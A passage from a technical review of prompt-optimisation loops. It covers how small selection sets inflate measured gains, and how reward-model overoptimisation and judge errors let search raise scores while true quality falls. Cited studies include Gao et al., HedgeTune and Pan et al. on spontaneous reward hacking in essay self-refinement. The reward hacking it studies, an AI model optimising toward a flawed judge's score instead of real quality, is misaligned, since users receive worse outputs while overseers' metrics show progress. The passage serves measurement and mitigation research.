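The larger set reduced inflation in all four settings, and the reduction was statistically significant in three and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). On TREC the larger set also produced better prompts, with extra held-out gains of 10.5 and 6.4 points. On GSM8K it made no clear difference, since no variant gained more than 3.1 points there, which left little improvement to detect with a better measurement.

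In an earlier, exploratory round of experiments on Banking77, the greedy loops with 16 items ended 5.4 points below their seed prompt, but this came from only three runs and wasn't significant. The loss did not replicate in the main study. There the loops ended 0.6 points below the seed on average, with four of eight runs losing accuracy, while their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. The selection scores badly overstated the loops' progress, but the loops did almost no damage to the prompt. This isn't over-optimisation by the definition used here, which requires true quality to fall.

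### How inflation builds up over rounds

Inflation grows quickly at first, then more slowly. The next table shows the incumbent's inflation in the main study, after subtracting the seed's good or bad luck on the same items.

| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

With a 16-item test set, more than half of the final inflation appeared within the first three rounds. Capping the search at ten rounds instead of twenty would have removed only a small part of it.

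Inflation grows more slowly over time because the loops stop accepting changes. Each accepted change raises the incumbent's inflation by the amount the score overstates its gain, so a round that rejects every candidate adds none. The 32 greedy runs with 16 items accepted 69 changes, or about two per run over twenty rounds. With 256 items they accepted 150, more than twice as many, but inflation was much lower because chance had far less effect on each change's measured gain.

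Hu and Tang suggest one reason why acceptances become rare, which they call lock-in. On a reused selection set, the error in a measured gain is the candidate's luck minus the incumbent's luck, so an incumbent that won by luck is hard to replace. Suppose the router company's loop has accepted candidate A, which passed 14 of the 16 tickets although its true pass rate is 75%. If results on different tickets are independent and a new candidate's luck is unrelated to the incumbent's, a new candidate with the same true rate would have had a 40% chance of beating the seed's 12 passes, but has only a 6% chance of beating A's 14. Lock-in would therefore protect the loop from further mistakes, but it would also make better prompts less likely to replace A. For a candidate with a true rate of 80%, the chance drops from 60% to 14%.

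The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. With 16 items, changes accepted against an incumbent that had won on those same items overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for new items. In one small experiment, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round, so that an incumbent's earlier luck would not make it harder to replace. On TREC with 64 items, three such runs accepted 33 changes and had a held-out gain of 14.4 points, while three ordinary runs accepted 16 changes and gained 21.3 points. But the runs with new sets also had fewer usable candidates per round, and in both groups the proposer's failure examples came from the selection set.

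They don't claim to have isolated the cause. Later candidates are rewrites of the incumbent and may inherit some of its luck, which would weaken lock-in by an unknown amount. Good rewrites were also becoming rarer. In the main exploratory runs with full held-out scoring, the share of candidates that measured better than the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. Over the same rounds, the share that gained more than 1.8 points on held-out items fell from 32% to 2.3%. A loop can stop accepting changes because its incumbent got a lucky score or because it finds no better candidates, and its own scores look the same in both cases.

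### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most rewrites do harm, accepting anything that scores above zero looks too lenient. When the measurement errors of the candidates are independent, with standard deviation $e$, the rule that maximises the expected gain of a single round accepts the best candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

If rewrites lose 1 point on average, the numbers from the worked example give a threshold of 7.8 points on 16 tickets, so a candidate has to pass at least two more tickets than the incumbent. On 256 tickets the threshold is half a point.

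Hu and Tang tried such a rule, taking $\mu$ and $s$ from pilot runs on the same task. It worked for single decisions on new items. A greedy decision on 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better. The improvement came almost entirely from rejecting more changes. The rule accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, but about 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, no better than greedy acceptance's 58%.

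The advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused set. At 16 items, loops with the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy loops on average. A second rule chose a candidate on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, and its loops ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant across all settings, but neither rule showed any sign of helping. McNemar's test, a standard significance test that uses only the items on which two prompts differ, reduced held-out gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points. With 16 items it accepted three changes in 32 runs, so most loops returned their seed. PACE, a sequential test that limits the chance of a false acceptance, needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items.

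Lock-in may explain part of this failure, because a prompt that scored well by luck already sets a high threshold for later ones. The TREC results also suggest a simpler reason, which is that the first rewrite was often a large improvement, and a rule strict enough to prevent later mistakes can reject it too.

### When most of the gain comes from the first rewrite

Later rounds helped some models much more than others. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models reached 38 to 54% of their final held-out gain after the first round, so later rounds roughly doubled the first-round gain. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 90 to 112% of its final gain after one round on TREC and Banking77. Its later rounds added nothing on average, so a cap of one round would have skipped nearly all of the search without reducing the average gain.

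Hu and Tang then started Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that an earlier run had improved, which is closer to the position of a company whose prompt has been in use for a while. On TREC only 5% of rewrites were better than their incumbent, and on Banking77 only 5% were better by more than 2 points. With 16 selection items, the loops still measured gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the changes on held-out items were −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, of which 4.6 and 2.0 points were real. The researchers added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others, so they treat the pooled comparison as exploratory, though the effect was in the same direction in both halves.

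### More items or more search at the same cost

In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA, the small validation set allowed about ten times as much search for the same number of scoring calls. At 2,250 calls, GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. On Banking77 the gains were 3.7 and 0.8 points, a difference that could be chance. The extra search made up for the poorer measurements, but the validation scores greatly overstated the gains. With 16 items, the gains measured on the validation set were 45.0 points on TREC and 22.5 on Banking77. In the conditions where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was up to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool consists of prompts that had already been selected on the validation set.

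They could also work out exactly which prompt a GEPA run would have returned at an earlier point, and so compare different lengths of the same search on the same items. Each cell gives the gain on the validation set, followed by the gain on held-out items.

| Task and validation items | 1,000 calls | 2,250 calls | 4,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 64 | 24.4 / 19.3 | 26.6 / 20.4 | 28.8 / 21.6 |
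| TREC, 256 | 15.9 / 18.9 | 17.0 / 19.0 | 19.5 / 18.1 |
| Banking77, 64 | 7.5 / 2.4 | 11.2 / 1.3 | 13.4 / 2.9 |
| Banking77, 256 | 2.9 / 1.2 | 4.5 / 0.8 | 5.1 / 0.5 |

In all four rows, four times as much search widened the gap between the two gains by 2 to 5 points. The held-out gain rose by about 2 points in one row and changed by less than a point in the others. Hu and Tang don't test this trend, and with five runs per row the individual steps are within the noise, but it is their study's most direct evidence on the effect of search length separate from test set size. Cutting the validation set from 256 items to 16 at 2,250 calls widened the gap by 28 points on TREC and 15 on Banking77, though these increases include the effect of the extra search that the smaller set allowed.

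MIPROv2 can't use evaluations that take little compute in the same way, because it writes its instructions before the trials begin. With 16 instructions and 24 trials, moving from 16 validation items to 256 raised its held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but required scoring sixteen times as many items. On Banking77, with 16 items, it returned prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the seed on average, while their validation scores showed a gain of 5 points. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the seed.

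Whether to test on more items or test more candidates therefore depends partly on how the optimiser would use the evaluations saved. Hu and Tang tried to find the best split for a plain loop, but their results were largely inconclusive. With 256 evaluations per round on TREC, testing one candidate on 256 items raised the held-out score by 16.7 points, eight candidates on 32 items raised it by 24.2, and sixteen on 16 items raised it by 14.6. Each figure comes from two runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

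### OPRO and the value of feedback between rounds

In 2023, Yang and colleagues reported that OPRO's prompts were often 5 to 20 points more accurate on the training items used to choose them than on test items. They suggested using a larger training set and fewer steps but did not test either remedy. In two experiments with a separate validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell along with training accuracy. They concluded that overfitting does less harm if it affects every candidate similarly, because the best prompt on the training items is then still the best elsewhere.

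Under Hu and Tang's model, this argument holds only in part. An error $c$ that all candidates share doesn't affect their ranking, but the individual errors $\eta_k$ do, and on 16 items they can be larger than the real differences between candidates.

Yang and colleagues also compared several rounds with one large round. On GSM8K, they had the proposer write 50 instructions at once without seeing their scores. None beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which had 64.4% training accuracy and 60.8% test accuracy. OPRO wrote eight instructions per step and learned from the scores. By its fifth step, it had found a prompt with 78.2% training accuracy and 76.3% test accuracy. On a second task, about understanding sports, test accuracy was 80.0% for the single large round and 84.5% for OPRO's fourth step. OPRO had scored at most about 40 new candidates by then, and its gap between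 training and test accuracy was no larger than the single round's. The first few rounds can therefore improve a prompt much more than the same number of candidates written without scores. These are single comparisons with Google models from 2023, but they are a good argument against capping every search at one round.

Newer studies still find that validation gains shrink on test items, though by very different amounts. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 prompts changed by an optimiser gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. *SPLICE* (2026) introduces another optimiser. On a sentiment task, the prompt its optimiser returned beat the seed by 5.9 points on validation (59.9% against 54.0%) but by only 0.1 points on test (56.3% against 56.2%).

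### A research agent with no shared topics

Hu and Tang's tasks are easy to score because they have fixed answers. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding case in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to improve two system prompts of an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes reports with citations. Language-model judges helped to score each report between 0 and 1, checking the answer and whether the cited sources supported the claims. The optimiser had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the test set had 500 tasks. No topic appeared in more than one set.

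GEPA produced only six new candidates in 240 runs of the agent. The best one raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, and the test score by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781. The validation gain therefore overstated the test gain by 0.123. Of that, 0.03 arose because the seed prompt happened to score lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks. The other 0.093 is selection inflation in the final prompt's validation score.

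The winning prompt gained almost nothing from memorisation, although nearly half of it by word count was a list of training questions with their answers. When Lumer and colleagues ran it on the 24 training questions, it beat the seed by 0.090, hardly more than on unseen topics. They attributed the gap to choosing the best candidate on few tasks with a noisy judge. When they repeated the whole optimisation with different random choices, all three test gains were positive, but the gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160, as one would expect from luck.

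The formula for a single round partly supports them. Judging by the variation in the test results, half the per-task variance between two prompts is again about 0.05. If all seven candidates were equally good, the best one's score on 24 tasks would be overstated by at most about 0.06, which is most but not all of 0.093. The formula also doesn't account for GEPA building new candidates on earlier winners.

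It is less clear that the judge's randomness mattered. A separate experiment combined three scores for each validation task, and the gap between validation and test gains was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single scoring. This is weak evidence, with only two runs of each version, but it makes sense statistically because repeated scoring reduces the judge's randomness but not the luck of which 24 tasks are in the set.

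In the same experiment, Lumer and colleagues replaced the detailed feedback on links, relevance and factual support with one overall number, and the test gain fell from +0.075 to −0.021. Giving the proposer less information worked for the code-writing agents in Bertran and colleagues' study, but here the feedback that made memorisation possible also showed what to fix.

### The problem of measuring a whole search procedure

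Anyone choosing a cap needs to know how good the returned prompt will be, on average, after a search with a given budget. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this quantity as

$$\theta(B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(W^{\text{new}},\hat a(B;D))\right].$$

Here $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt that a search with budget $B$ returns from development items $D$, and $\mu$ is its expected score on a new item $W^{\text{new}}$. The average is over new items, different development sets and the search's randomness. A plot of $\theta(B)$ against $B$ would show where further search stops improving the expected score on new items. The score of one winning prompt is a poor substitute because it comes from one run and is measured on the items used to select that prompt.

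Estimating $\theta(B)$ directly would require many repeated searches. The SIREN method is more limited and uses only the shortlist of candidates at the end of one search. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, using one half to set a weight for each candidate and the other to score the weighted mixture. In experiments on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models, the winning candidate's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference on average. The difference did not grow steadily as the budget rose from 500,000 tokens to 6.5 million, and in one of the four series it fell from 5.2 points to 2.1.

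The comparison can't show that longer searches do no extra harm, though it appears to. SIREN's weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so a candidate with 35% accuracy gets only 5% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and most people would not deploy an average prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared each way of reporting with the performance of its own choice on fresh data, the winner's score was off by only 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24. Most of the 1 to 3 points came from comparing a best prompt with a near-average one. The small remaining error shows how accurate a winner's score can be when the final choice is made on items that the search never used. In their simulations, where only the number of candidates changed, the overstatement did increase with that number.

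### A small audit of the final prompt

Most users of a prompt loop won't repeat the search many times, but they can test the result once. Hu and Tang looked at 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the true gain over the seed averaged 6.2 points. The gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. They then scored the seed and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 items not used in selection. This removed the bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used in the search.

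An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average gain, so an audit of this size can show that a 25-point gain is false but can't confirm a 3-point gain. Doubling the audit to 128 items reduces the error to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving differences of a few points would take a few hundred items.

A correction based on the loop's own records needs no new data but is less reliable. It estimates $h^2$ from the candidates' results and shrinks each accepted gain accordingly. This nearly eliminated the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points, because it subtracted too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks.

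The audit is most useful after a search on a small set. For loops with 256 selection items, the measured gain had a typical error of 4.7 points, lower than the 6.7 points for a 64-item audit. An audit of any size that uses the same scorer would catch the router company's candidate A but not candidate B.

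## How scorer errors can make further search harmful

Luck on small test sets rarely left Hu and Tang's final prompts much worse than the seed, but scorer errors like the one behind candidate B can do more damage. If the judge is wrong, further search can keep raising the score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Whether a scorer error leads to this depends on which outputs the scorer overrates.

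### Errors that slow progress without reversing it

Suppose the judge gives every reply 10 points more than it deserves, on a scale of 0 to 100. Wahi uses a constant offset of this kind to show that an imperfect score need not cause harm. If true quality is $R$ and the score is $\hat R=R+10$, the reply with the highest score is also the best reply, so best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. The offset also cancels out of a prompt loop's measured gain:

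$$\left[R(c')+10\right]-\left[R(c)+10\right]=R(c')-R(c).$$

The company would overstate its assistant's quality by 10 points in every round, but the loop would still choose the right prompts. The offset matters only if a rule compares the score with a fixed target, for example by stopping the search at 90 points.

Best-of-n only needs a scorer that ranks replies correctly, but this isn't enough for prompt search, because a prompt's score is an average over many replies. Suppose a judge passes every reply that deserves at least 60 points and fails the rest. A prompt whose replies all deserve 59 points gets a pass rate of 0%. A prompt whose replies deserve 60 points half the time and 0 points the other half gets 50%. The search would choose the second prompt, even though its replies deserve only 30 points on average and the judge never scores a worse reply above a better one.

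True quality can keep rising with further search even when the scorer makes random errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed. As in Hu and Tang's model, the average share of a measured lead that is real equals true quality's share of the score's variance. Here, though, $Z$ is the scorer's lasting error, so adding test items doesn't reduce it. If $X$ and $Z$ have equal variances, half of any measured lead is real on average, so true quality rises half as fast as the score.

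Further search lowers quality only if the scorer's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Few ordinary answers are that long, so they would hardly reveal the problem, but a search for high scores would find more and more overlong answers.

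### A fitted curve of gold quality

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this decline, but collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judgement instead. This gold model labelled pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then used each proxy to select replies by best-of-n and scored those replies with the gold model.

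As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, this formula fits the gain in gold score over ordinary replies:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it then declines. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at

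$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

The gain there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone.

Let $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, both invented values, and measure the gold score in standard deviations. The gold score then peaks at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 draws.

| Replies drawn | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
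| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With 60,000 draws, the result is hardly better than with four. But the peak is very broad because $d$ grows so slowly with n. Sixteen draws give 90% of the largest possible gain, and 1,000 give 95%. The peak's position also depends heavily on the scorer. If a better scorer halves $\beta$, the peak moves from 4 nats (147 draws) to 16 nats (about 24 million draws).

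Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and $\beta$ was lower for larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the replies instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

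In the same experiments, a curve fitted to one kind of search doesn't fit another. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the gold score followed a different formula, $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, and both the improvement and the decline took far more KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for gold quality. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

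All of these results use a model as the gold judgement, so they leave out any difference between that model and what people actually want. They also come from GPT-3-era models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws. They asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ that train the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gain from a change of $K$ nats is at most

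$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold quality and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the scorer's limited training data caps the gain, and further optimisation can't raise that cap. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\ln n-1$, so the number of draws worth making grows no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons.

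In the experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992 for $\sqrt{\ln M}$), so the exact form is uncertain. Under either formula, extra training data brings steeply diminishing returns. The theory gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict that quality falls beyond it.

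### The four shapes

Khalaf and colleagues define the decline formally. Let $\theta$ be a setting, such as n, for which larger values raise both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if some value $\theta^\dagger$ gives higher true quality than every larger value. They call the largest such $\theta^\dagger$ the hacking threshold.

To find out when this happens, they describe each reply by its percentile $u$ among the model's ordinary replies, as in the derivation of the KL formula. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected true quality of the reply that best-of-n returns is

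$$f(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du.$$

Four simple choices of $q(u)$ produce the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe. The last four columns give the expected true quality.

| Shape | $q(u)$ | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | $u$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gain, then loss | $u-u^{20}$ | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Immediate loss | $1-u$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
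| Loss, then gain | $1-u+u^{20}$ | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

In the second row, higher scores indicate better replies up to about the 85th percentile, but quality then falls, reaching zero at the very top. Selecting from a few draws therefore mostly avoids bad replies, while selecting from many returns the overrated ones. In the fourth row, the scorer gives worse replies higher scores except near the top of its range, so a short search lowers quality and a long one improves it.

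Khalaf and colleagues predict that quality will first rise and then fall as the number of draws, n, increases if quality rises with the score at the bottom of the scale and falls with it at the top. They predict the reverse if quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top. In the first case, the turning point can come before n = 1, so even a second draw does harm.

They also state that no other shape is possible for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too strong. One counterexample is $q(u)=10u-18u^2+9.5u^3$, which rises until about the 41st percentile, falls until the 85th and rises again. Average quality under best-of-n is 1.375 for one draw, 1.467 for two, 1.398 for eight and 1.466 for 64, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the four shapes do cover every case in which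 $q(u)$ changes direction at most once. A judge with two separate weaknesses may not meet that condition, and then the first fall in quality doesn't mean that further search will keep doing harm.

### HedgeTune and the data it needs

If quality has a single peak, one can look for it directly. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does this for best-of-n in five steps:

1. Collect a sample of replies that have both a proxy score and a true score.
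2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ in the sample.
3. Use the pairs to estimate the slope of expected true quality, $f'(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)(1+n\ln u)u^{n-1}du$.
4. Find the value of n at which this slope is zero, with a standard numerical method such as bisection.
5. Round it to a whole number.

For $q(u)=u-u^{20}$, the slope of expected quality in $n$ is $1/(n+1)^2-20/(n+20)^2$, which is zero at $n=\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Four and five draws both give an expected quality of 0.633, the highest possible. A zero slope can also mark a minimum, so a user has to check the values on either side. For the loss-then-gain function in the table, the slope is also zero at about 4.5, but that is the worst choice of $n$.

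HedgeTune therefore needs true scores, at least for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply them. In their more realistic experiment, an established reward model scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total. A company could use far fewer, but it would need enough of them near the top of the judge's scale. Best-of-100 returns a reply from the top 1% about 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 rated replies contains only about ten from that range.

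The same method can tune how strongly the score influences the choice in soft best-of-n. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of replies. From about 50 draws, tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When the score was wrong throughout its range, the best setting gave it no influence on the choice.

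Softer selection has helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidates (N) grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. The researchers tried several strengths of soft selection with 75 candidates, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes best-of-N pessimistic about scores that may be too high, without changing the reward model.

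*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune to several scorers at once. The method uses gold scores for replies to a small number of questions to set a weight for each scorer, which can be negative if the scorer tends to be wrong. The paper also shows that correlated errors limit the benefit of adding scorers. If m equally good scorers have normally distributed errors with correlation $\eta$, together they are equivalent to $m/(1+\eta(m-1))$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above two.

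Another remedy is to cap the reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a cap limits how far a model moves from its starting behaviour when the method also penalises KL divergence. A plain prompt loop has no such penalty. The router company's pass-or-fail judge already gives a bounded score, and candidate B still exploits the judge.

### Where the defect lies and how often the search reaches it

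Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible replies, a to e, and two scorers each overrate some of them.

| Reply | Probability | True quality | Scorer with rare defects | Scorer with a common defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

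The first scorer overrates replies d and e, which the model rarely produces. The second overrates reply a, which is worthless and which the model produces half the time. The next table shows the average true quality of the reply that best-of-n returns under each scorer.

| Replies drawn | Rare defects | Common defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
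| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

With the common defect, quality falls from the second draw, and most of it is gone by the fourth. With the rare defects, selection more than doubles quality before it starts to fall. The chance that at least one d or e appears is 28% with eight draws and 93% with 64. If d and e were each ten times rarer, and a were more common by the same total amount, quality would peak at 20 draws instead of eight, and its highest value would rise from 0.68 to 0.85.

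Wahi also models prompt search with a formula that can change the five probabilities only in one coordinated way and within a limit. The modelled search ends at a quality of 0.60 with the rare defects, never concentrating on e, but falls to 0.04 with the common defect. Real prompts don't follow this formula, but the example shows that limiting the search gives little protection against a defect close to the starting behaviour.

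A judge's ordinary accuracy isn't enough to predict when the decline will begin. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where each reply is either correct or incorrect. A second draw helps if a correct reply outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws, only the highest scores in each group matter. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, quality rises and then falls when correct replies have the higher mean ($\mu_c>\mu_w$) but incorrect replies have the wider spread ($\sigma_w>\sigma_c$).

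The highest of n normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n},\qquad n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

$n^*$ is only a rough guide to where incorrect replies begin to win. Suppose correct replies score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. Then $n^*$ is about 7 if incorrect replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 if theirs is 1.25. Yet a correct reply outscores an incorrect one in 71% of pairs in the first case and 73% in the second, so a routine check of the judge would hardly distinguish the two cases.

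### When each round writes new prompts

The theory of best-of-n assumes that every candidate comes from the same distribution, as when one model answers the same prompt a thousand times. In a prompt loop, each accepted change affects what the proposer writes next. Suppose one rewrite in fifty contains a phrase that the judge overrates. Once the loop accepts one of these rewrites, most later ones may keep the phrase. The phrase then no longer sets a candidate apart, and the loop starts selecting for something else the judge overrates. A relationship between score and quality measured in the first round may therefore be wrong by the tenth.

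The number of rounds also doesn't meet Khalaf and colleagues' definition of a search setting, because adding rounds doesn't always raise both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Greedy acceptance keeps the incumbent's score from falling on a reused selection set, but its expected score on new tickets can still fall. A later rewrite can also bring the assistant's behaviour closer to the seed's again. Their theory also assumes that no two outputs have the same score, but a prompt tested on 16 tickets by a pass-or-fail judge can have only 17 different scores.

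Applying HedgeTune to prompts would be expensive for the same reasons. Each data point would be a whole prompt with a gold rating. For 20 rounds of four candidates on 16 tickets, support staff would have to rate 1,280 replies to produce only 80 pairs of scores. Each pair would still depend partly on which 16 tickets happened to be chosen, and the pairs would come from a mixture of distributions, because the distribution would change whenever the loop accepted a prompt.

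Reinforcement learning resembles prompt search in that each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. The rise in the proxy score might therefore measure optimisation pressure in a prompt loop better than the number of rounds does, but their experiments don't test this.

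They also considered replacing the scorer during optimization. If a new reward model is trained on fresh feedback at k equally spaced points, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up, then the final gold score of reinforcement learning rises by $\beta d\ln k$. This result is calculated from the fitted curve, not measured in an experiment. It suggests that keeping one judge for the whole search has a disadvantage, because the judge is never retrained on the outputs that exploit it.

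The fitted curves from Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describe selecting a model's replies or training the model. None relates gold quality to rounds of prompt search, so they can't be used to set a cap on rounds. Wahi reports cases from production prompt loops, but treats them as evidence of particular failures, not as points on a complete curve.

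Measuring such a curve would take repeated runs and gold ratings on held-out items, but it might need fewer ratings than the number of rounds suggests, because only the seed prompt and the accepted prompts have to be rated. Hu and Tang's greedy loops accepted two to five changes per run on average. At that rate, with 100 held-out tickets, staff would have to rate 300 to 600 replies per run to show whether quality fell at any point in the twenty rounds.

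## What longer loops have done to prompts and outputs

Most direct evidence on prompt search comes from comparing a finished prompt with its seed, which can show harm but not when it began. One research group had people rate quality after every round, but its loop revised essays instead of prompts.

### Essays that people rated after every round

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, giving six versions of each, including the original. One copy of the model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote it. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so the results may not apply to current models.

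For the gold judgement, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same marking guide as the judge. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated more than one version from the same sequence.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the raters did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's scores stayed level. Grammar and punctuation was the only one of the marking guide's four parts where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too high, but the human scores for those essays rose towards the end.

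Each rewrite in this loop replaces the previous version even if it scores lower, so the gap comes from the judge's scoring errors rather than from selecting lucky scores. Seeing earlier rounds seems to have caused much of the error. When the same model scored the essays one at a time, without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see, either one or three each, which gave 92 sequences per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the marking guide in the same way. This is plausible, but each combination covered only 23 essays, so there may still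 have been a gap when the numbers differed.

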